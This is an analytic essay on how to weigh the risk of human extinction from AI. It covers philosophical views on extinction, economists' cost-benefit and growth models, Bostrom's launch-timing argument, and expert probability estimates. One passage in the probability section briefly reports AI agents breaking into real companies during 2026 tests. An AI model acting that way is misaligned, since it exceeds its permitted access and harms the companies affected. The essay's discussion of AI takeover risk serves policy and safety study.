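A medical researcher who learned that an asteroid was going to kill everyone might well stop looking for a cure. It could be decades away, and even if she found one tomorrow, few patients would have long to benefit from it. This is hardly surprising, since people usually give up on goals they cannot reach. Scheffler is more interested in her attitude before she heard about the asteroid. She had always known that she might die before anyone found a cure, yet she worked cheerfully. The deaths of everyone else would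 make her work pointless in a way that her own death did not. He expects the same to be true for people who reform institutions, build bridges or keep up a tradition.

Some of the researcher's horror would be for friends and relatives who will die young. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end when the youngest generation dies. James imagines such widespread apathy that people lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive their interest. Her narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine but rarely does.

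Scheffler supposes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do. Perhaps even reading a novel or eating a good meal gets some of its value from the place of a human life in a long chain of generations. Nobody has ever been in this situation, so the claim is a conjecture, as he says himself. The closest case is that of the Crow, who found after the buffalo were gone that acts which had once been brave no longer meant anything. The Crow had lost their way of life, but they could still expect to have descendants.

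He also argues that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival, or even the survival of those they love. Everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, and people don't treat this as a catastrophe, but they would treat universal infertility as one.

### Does the future matter more than the present?

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that this comparison is a fallacy. Imagine a traveller who crosses a desert with apples and oranges instead of water. If she loses the apples, she can live on the oranges. If she then loses the oranges too, she dies. That doesn't make the oranges more important, because she could have lost them first and lived on the apples. Suppose both kinds of fruit together are worth 110 to her, either kind alone 100, and no fruit nothing. Whichever kind she loses second will seem worth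 ten times as much as the kind she loses first.

James's novel also combines two losses, since the living will die and nobody will come after them. To find out which loss is worse, we would need to know how people would feel if they could live on for thousands of years with no successors. Hiller suspects that many would choose that. He adds that society in the novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age, when there will be nobody young to look after them. They hoard out of self-interest, so their behavior is weak evidence of how much they value future generations.

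In a review of Scheffler's lectures for Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston objects that something can be necessary for everything else we value without mattering more than those things do. Without the Big Bang there would have been nothing to value, but nobody loves the Big Bang more than their children. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection. He points out that people need oxygen but don't care about it for its own sake, as they do about humanity's survival. His reply supports the claim that humanity's survival matters to people, but not that it matters more to them than their families do.

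It is also unclear how far into the future people need humanity to last. Johnston recalls the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because the end is billions of years away, and they would laugh less if it were six months away. Perhaps each person needs only a few generations to follow them. But those generations will need successors too, and since some generation has to be the last, Johnston wonders whether the human future is a kind of Ponzi scheme. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a strong reason to fear extinction in this century, but a much weaker one to care whether humanity lasts for ten thousand years or ten million.

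### Timmerman's reply

Scheffler mostly describes how people would react to the end of humanity, whereas Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, asks how they ought to react. He imagines Alice, an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she hears that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, and she always knew it would melt by dawn. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value her work any less.

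In his view, most people could make up for what they lost. Most jobs mainly benefit people who are already alive. The cancer researcher could work to relieve poverty instead, and others could retrain as therapists, since many people would need one. Nobody would have to save fuel or water for later generations. People who took up new projects might have lives at least as good as they had expected.

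Timmerman still thinks sorrow would be appropriate. A couple who had chosen their jobs and home with children in mind would have made those sacrifices for nothing, however happy they later became. There would also be a less personal reason to grieve. If astronomers expected happy, intelligent beings to evolve on a distant planet, and then found that a black hole would destroy it first, people could reasonably be sorry, even though no one had ever lived there.

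He acknowledges that his optimism holds only while society keeps working, most people have many years ahead of them, and there are enough worthwhile projects, which would become scarcer as the population shrank. The last decades of an infertile world would meet none of these conditions. The youngest people would be old, with nobody to nurse them or grow their food.

If an AI system killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to despair or find a new project, so Scheffler's point about motivation would not apply. But in another passage, quoted in Boston Review, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers to cure people's despair either by restoring humanity's future or by giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in that future. He expects people to think the drug a much worse offer. If he is right, they want their lives actually to belong to a continuing history,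 and sudden extinction would deprive them of this even if they never found out.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Some philosophers reject Parfit's ranking altogether. The philosopher Émile Torres clarifies the disagreement by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the resulting state of being extinct. Similarly, a person can fear dying without fearing being dead.

Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, and being extinct adds no further harm. On *further-loss views*, which include those of Parfit and Frick, being extinct is a loss on top of any suffering and death. On *pro-extinctionist views*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. To see how these views differ, suppose a superintelligence either kills everyone or persuades everyone, by honest argument, to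 have no children.

| View | It kills everyone | It persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the early deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss | Very bad, because of the deaths and the lost future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist, in most versions | Very bad while it happens, but better afterwards | Good |

Many equivalence views start from the person-affecting view that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. People who never exist can't miss the lives they might have had, so Jan Narveson concluded that nobody has a duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. If everyone freely chose to be childless, no living person would have grounds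 to object, and people who never existed could not object. On this view, extinction is wrong only when it harms living people against their will. The difference between Parfit's two wars is then 80 million more deaths, plus any extra misery the victims suffer from knowing that nobody will survive.

These views agree with the common belief that couples do nothing wrong by remaining childless. But most people also think it wrong to have a child who is certain to live in agony and die young. If a happy child gains nothing by coming into existence, it is unclear how a miserable child loses by it. Defenders can reply that the miserable child will exist and have a complaint, while a happy child who is never conceived will not. Other philosophers argue that we can benefit people by bringing them into existence, even though they would not have been worse off if they had never existed. If they are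 right, the lives that extinction would prevent do count, though perhaps for less than the lives of people who already exist.

Mogensen warns that it is hard to avoid this dispute by claiming both that new lives are neutral and that extinction would be bad because humanity is worth conserving. "Neutral" can't mean "of exactly equal value". Suppose that a world with an extra happy person, Ann, is exactly as good as one without her, and that a world where Ann is happier still is also exactly as good as one without her. Then the two worlds with Ann are equally good even though she is happier in one of them, which is absurd. So adding Ann must make the world neither better nor worse, nor leave it exactly as good. But if adding people is neutral in this sense, it can cancel out other gains. If humanity survives, something worth conserving survives, but billions of new people also come into existence,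 so the overall result may be no better than extinction.

### Views on which extinction would be no loss

Pro-extinctionists go further. Arthur Schopenhauer thought the earth would have been better off as lifeless as the moon. David Benatar, the best-known defender of a similar view today, argues that bringing someone into existence always harms them. He says the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who never exists therefore avoids all pain and is deprived of nothing. This reasoning implies that never existing is better than a long, happy life with a single toothache, which very few people can believe.

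Others object on behalf of animals and the natural world. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor remarked in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our disappearance with a hearty "Good riddance!" This challenge is more serious, because billions of animals suffer in farms and slaughterhouses that people could close but mostly choose not to. Still, humans are the only animals who can recognise this as wrong and campaign to end it. Human extinction would end farming but not predation, hunger and disease among wild animals, and nobody would be left who might learn how to relieve that suffering.

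Almost none of these writers want anyone to kill people. Benatar accepts extinction only if it comes about because people stop having children, and he allows that even this might cause the last generation enough hardship to justify some births to reduce it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group, likewise asks only that people not have children. The exceptions are on the fringe, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for killing everyone.

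### Eight billion deaths

If AI killed everyone, it would cut short about eight billion lives. Further-loss theorists, equivalence theorists and most pro-extinctionists would all condemn that, and they need not appeal to future generations to do so. On an equivalence view, it would be the worst catastrophe possible, since none could have more victims. It might also cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

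The number of people who would die is hard to take in. Reading out their names at one per second, day and night, would take about 250 years. Anders thought that people could build weapons whose effects they could not imagine or respond to with adequate feeling.

This agreement covers only extinction by killing, not a humanity that dwindles by choice or lives comfortably under machines it can no longer control. People don't need to accept Parfit's ranking to want to stop an AI system that might kill everyone. The ranking matters when they have to choose between dangers, such as a small chance that AI kills everyone and a larger chance of a war or pandemic that kills billions but leaves survivors.

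## Weighing the risk with numbers

A government deciding whether to spend money on guard rails or on cleaner air can compare the two by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Economists and philosophers who apply this method to AI reach very different answers, from stopping work on it immediately to accepting a high risk that it kills everyone. Much of the difference comes from whose lives they count and what they expect people to gain if AI goes well.

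### Counting only people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk, or by checking how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

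Now suppose that a safety programme cuts everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points in a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States. The benefit is

$$0.001 \times 340\text{ million} \times \$10\text{ million} = \$3.4\text{ trillion}$$

The programme would save 340,000 lives on average, and it would be worth paying for at any cost below $3.4 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points this decade. Such a catastrophe could leave nearly 4 billion survivors, so each American's risk of death falls by only about 0.055 percentage points. That saves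 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

The least certain figure is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is easiest to believe for the measures against pandemics, which would get most of the money and address a risk with a historical record. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. The calculation makes a good case for the whole package but doesn't show what another $100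 billion for AI safety would achieve.

Economists also measure the value of a statistical life from much smaller risks. In the $3.4 trillion example, a family of four would have to value the programme at $40,000. Many families who would pay a few hundred dollars for a safer car could not afford that, however much they wanted to live.

### How much risk would great wealth justify?

People might also have to decide whether to build a dangerous technology that would make them much richer. Suppose it multiplies everyone's consumption by $k$ but has a probability $p$ of killing everyone. Let $u(c)$ be the value of a year of life to someone who consumes $c$, and let death have a value of zero. The gamble breaks even when

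$$(1-p)\,u(kc) = u(c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - \frac{u(c)}{u(kc)}$$

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) estimates the value of a year of life today. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million for an American with 40 years left to live, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the average person's yearly consumption of roughly $40,000. So if today's consumption is 1 unit, $u(1) = 6$.

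The answer then depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year, and $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$. A tenfold increase in consumption raises that value from 6 to 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 per cent.

Economists describe a faster decline with a higher curvature parameter, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When it is 3, each doubling adds only a quarter as much as the one before. The value of a year becomes

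$$u(c) = 6.5 - \frac{1}{2c^2}$$

This also equals 6 at today's consumption, but a tenfold increase in consumption raises it only to 6.495. The break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.495, or about 8 per cent. Even infinite wealth could not raise the value of a year above 6.5, so no amount of money would justify a risk of 8 per cent. Jones (2025) remarks in slides for a talk that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

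### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In one of his models, Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the extra growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

$$10\% > 1\% \times (\text{value of a year of life} \div \text{yearly consumption})$$

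People should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. Under logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is about 4 per cent.

If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead, the average American should never start using the AI, even under logarithmic utility. But someone who lives on a tenth of the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 3.7 times her own consumption, so she would accept the same gamble because she has more to gain from growth. She can't take it alone, though, because the AI that might make her rich might also kill the people who refused.

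In Jones's other model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking, in per cent.

| Curvature | Faster growth | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (1.01) | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
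| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 |

At a curvature of 3, the cutoff for infinite consumption is about a third of the 7.7 per cent limit in the simple calculation. It is lower because, even without AI, ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually bring people most of what extra consumption can add to their lives.

The last column is very different because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. If AI cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 200. Jones points out that a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI, so a fall in one risk can make up for a rise in the other.

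That argument requires the medical benefits to come from the dangerous AI. If people could get the same cures from safer, more specialised systems, they would have no reason to take the larger risk for them. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include waiting, and a 2025 correction to his code showed that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

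Jones raises a more basic problem with his own models. In them, a plague that is certain to kill 10 per cent of people is exactly as bad as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying. Parfit would object that the plague leaves survivors who can rebuild, and Jones acknowledges that people who care about this difference might accept much less risk.

### How much to spend on safety

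Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. He first notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

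What people should actually spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, $s$, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of remaining life}$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 for an average American. If the risk is 1 per cent and the effectiveness only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend a little under 2 per cent of their income.

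Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, effectiveness is about 0.28 instead of 0.01, which explains most of the gap between the two estimates. Spending the recommended amount would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

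Since nobody knows the right figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For instance, if spending a whole year's national income would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, people should spend nothing even when the risk is 1 per cent.

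One per cent of American income is nearly $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because Shulman and Thornley priced a list of projects, while Jones calculated how much people should spend if more money kept buying more safety. His results are a good reason to find out whether more money would keep buying more safety, but a weaker reason to spend hundreds of billions before anybody has proposed projects that could use the money well.

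### Bostrom's case for an early launch

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that anyone who wants to delay superintelligence has to count the deaths it might have prevented. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will soon die without an operation and might die during it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

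His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live for about another 1,400 years. A launch that has a probability $x$ of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

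$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit is based on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom accepts that most people don't value extra years this way, since few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He therefore also tries a model in which each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. This mild adjustment would lower the limit in the simple model only to about 93 per cent.

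People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of dying now, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Let $r$ be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

and then launch. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, $r$ is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 per cent. At that point, another year's work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die while waiting for a launch that would have saved them. Someone who started with a risk of 50 per cent would wait about nine years. Someone who started with 10 per cent would launch at once.

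If progress on safety reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold rises to 69 per cent. A decision-maker who followed this model would launch a system even if it was more likely than not to kill everyone, because so many people now alive would die before it became much safer.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, a short pause at a particular time is usually best. He expects safety research to go fastest once there is a finished system to study, so he suggests reaching that stage quickly and then waiting a few months or years before using the system widely. He thinks an earlier or badly run pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work to secret military projects. He notes that the old, sick and poor have most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

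The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this sort of accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. He also worries that politicians might take Bostrom's paper literally as a guide to policy. When the paper appeared on LessWrong as *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter objected that it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". A reply defends it as one part of a larger moral view. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that he has left the question of future generations for later work.

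The comparison with surgery fits individuals but not humanity. Everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, but humanity can lose 170,000 people a day and carry on, because others are born and take over their work. A heart patient also decides for herself whether to take the risk, while the people who launch a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion others, many of whom would refuse.

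The argument also depends on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that people could reasonably wait far longer if other research were about to defeat ageing. If age-related decline were about to fall by 90 per cent, for example, he suggests that it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years.

### Bostrom's rule

In 2002 Bostrom had proposed a contrary rule of thumb, which he called "maxipok". Under this rule, people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

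The rule makes sense if future lives count and there could be a great many of them. If 500 trillion people are still to come, as Carl Sagan calculated, then lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 500 million lives on average. Delay would sacrifice very little of that future. If civilization could last a billion years, postponing all its benefits by ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of its future, which is no worse than a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. Bostrom rarely favours waiting more than a few years when he applies the same arithmetic only to people alive now.

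Shulman and Thornley think that governments can't follow such a rule, because it would demand too much of people alive today. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies where people trained to restart civilization. Voters would soon vote that government out. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would bring almost as much safety, and that voters would accept it.

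Caring about future generations doesn't always make people more cautious. In Jones's growth model, someone who gives the distant future almost full weight should accept almost no risk for the sake of wealth. But if AI also made people live longer, every later generation would benefit too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year, so if lifespans doubled, twice as many people would be alive at any time. Someone who simply added up everyone's happiness would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent for that. Maxipok would forbid the gamble unless turning it down were even more dangerous.

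### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to consider preventing it astronomically valuable, because a civilization that survives one great danger may soon be destroyed by another. This is counterintuitive, since a bigger danger usually deserves more attention.

Suppose that humanity has the same chance $r$ of going extinct in every century, and that each century it survives is worth $v$. The expected value of the future is

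$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose that people remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. They are certain to get through the first century, and every later term loses one factor of $(1-r)$:

$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \cdots = \frac{v}{r}$$

The difference between the two sums is $v$, so eliminating the risk for a century adds only one century's value. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected future grows from four centuries to five, and if it is 1 per cent, from 99 to 100. Removing a 20 per cent risk therefore gains no more than removing a 1 per cent risk, though it is presumably much harder.

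One century of human life is still worth a great deal. Everyone now alive has an interest in it, so Thorstad's argument doesn't affect the case based on living people. It challenges only the further claim that preventing extinction matters so much that other goals hardly count by comparison.

The result changes if later centuries are safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and $q$ in every later century. Removing this century's risk then gains $0.2 \times v/q$.

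| Risk in each later century | Gain from removing this century's 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1 century's value |
| 1 per cent | 20 |
| 0.1 per cent | 200 |
| 0.01 per cent | 2,000 |

The "time of perils" hypothesis, as Thorstad calls it, is that risk is high now but will soon be very low. In *High risk low reward*, he argues that the evidence for it is weak. The gain also depends on how soon the danger passes. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent for ten more centuries before falling to 0.1 per cent, the gain would drop from 200 centuries' value to about 22, because humanity would probably die out before it reached safety.

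Some people expect AI itself to end the perilous period. Bostrom, for instance, suggests that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, surviving the arrival of AI would be worth far more than one century. But this requires AI to keep the later risk very low for a very long time, and a safe first decade with a superintelligence would not be enough to show that it can.

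*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the risk might be very low even if it never changes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity an expected future of 1,000 years. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. A tenth of Stern's risk gives an expected future of 10,000 years. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800. The expected future is longer because the longest futures can contribute most to the average, even if they are unlikely.

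So Thorstad's objection works best against people who are sure the risk will remain high, and few people can be sure of that. Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that correcting common errors in these calculations lowers the value of preventing extinction well below the leading estimates. Prevention might still be valuable enough to justify a great deal of work.

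### How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI?

All these calculations need a probability. The best-known estimates come from individual philosophers, surveys of AI researchers and a forecasting tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. The tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events over shorter periods.

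| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% or 10% (median) |
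| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The estimates differ partly because the questions did. The tournament counted an event as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, so a world with billions of people living under the control of machines would not qualify. The surveys counted such a world if the disempowerment was permanent and severe. But different questions can't explain why the tournament's experts gave an estimate eight times as high as its superforecasters, since both groups answered the same question.

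Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or a similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have drawn the lower figure. These were different groups, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but the result suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate.

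The mean answers to that survey were above 10 per cent because some researchers gave very high figures. The choice between median and mean can change a decision. If nine advisers put a risk at 1 per cent and one puts it at 91, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 10. Someone calculating an expected value should use the mean if they trust all ten advisers equally, but not if they think the tenth is unreliable.

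Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, but forecasters have one on AI progress, and it is poor. According to Shulman and Thornley, forecasters in August 2021 predicted how AI systems would score on four tests the following June. On two of the tests, the actual score fell outside the range that forecasters were 90 per cent sure would contain it. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, whereas in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

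These errors make the superforecasters' very low figure harder to rely on, since capable AI arrived sooner than they expected. But they don't show that the true risk is 5 or 10 per cent, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep control of it. The experts were closer on the Olympiad, but many of them chose to work on AI risk because they already thought the risk was high.

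The estimates in the table were all made before AI agents broke into real companies during tests in 2026. Those incidents should probably raise the estimates of anyone who had doubted that AI systems would do this. The size of the increase depends on whether more capable systems would be as easy to stop.

Even the old spread is wide enough to reverse some decisions. If AI brings faster growth but no medical advances, and the curvature parameter is 3, only a risk below 1.9 per cent is worth taking. Someone who believes the superforecasters should then go ahead with AI, but someone who believes the experts in the same tournament should not. If AI would also halve the death rate, both should go ahead, and so should someone who accepts Ord's 10 per cent. Two people who agree on the probability of extinction can therefore disagree about whether to build AI if only one of them expects it to reduce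 deaths from other causes.

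## Weighing the risk when the numbers cannot be trusted

An insurer can price a fire policy using records of the thousands of houses that burn down every year. There are no such records for human extinction, which can happen only once, and we know of no earlier civilizations that built superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent therefore both come from judgement.

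Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Imagine two universes that each start with a million inhabited planets. Nothing ever destroys a planet in the first, but some physical process has destroyed all but a thousand in the second. The people on those thousand planets look back on the same unbroken history as everyone in the first universe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, credit this point to Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who made it in 2005 about particle physics experiments.

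A calm record can also mislead people about lesser disasters. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the 2008 financial crash. Economists had called the stable decades before it "the great moderation", and anyone who judged the risk of a crash from those years would have thought it small. After a crash, regulators can at least prepare for the next one.

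*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to respond to warnings, denies that a lack of statistics makes AI a special case. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the engineers who opposed the launch had no large set of trials to point to either. The essay argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice.

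### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the probability people should actually use as

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million. The first term is about one in a billion, so the total is roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument.

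One in a thousand is not a harsh guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a mistake can kill.

A calculation can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos understood the physics of their new hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of the model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a later bomb, Castle Romeo, exploded with three times the predicted force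 because of the same error. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

Safety reports contain mistakes too. Before physicists at Brookhaven in New York switched on a new particle collider, an influential analysis put the risk that it would turn the earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, far higher than two in a billion. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case had ignored the survivors' bias described above. They corrected it and found an even lower risk, but nobody had known when the collider started that the flaw was harmless.

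Several independent arguments give much better protection than one. If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Physicists used this approach to show that the Large Hadron Collider would not make dangerous black holes. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and then considered what would happen if the black holes didn't.

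For AI, the formula matters most to people who think that the danger is negligible. Suppose someone argues that the risk is one in a thousand. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 per cent risk in that case, the overall risk is

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.0208$$

or about 2 per cent. Doubt can also lower an estimate. With the same allowance for error, an argument that puts the risk at 50 per cent supports a figure of only 42. The correction is one-sided only for very small estimates, since almost any mistake in those would conceal a larger risk.

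### Jonas and Gardiner on the worst case

Some philosophers prefer a rule that doesn't need a probability. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed one of the strictest, that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. Jonas thought that people were becoming more able to change the world but less able to foresee the results. Pascal had advised people to stake a finite life on an infinite reward. Jonas worried about the opposite bet, staking everything on a gain that may turn out to be worth nothing.

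Jonas's rule protects humanity's "essence" as well as its existence, so it plausibly also covers a world in which people live on under machines they can't control. But the rule sets no probability of disaster below which humanity no longer counts as being at stake. If a one-in-a-trillion chance still counts, the rule forbids almost everything.

Another approach is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Philosophers call this maximin. In a simple version of the choice about AI, it gives a clear answer:

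| | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | Great wealth and new cures | Extinction |
| Don't build it | Life much as it is | Life much as it is |

Maximin picks the second row. It would also keep people from ever crossing a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore recommends it only under four conditions:

1. The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
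2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum they can guarantee.
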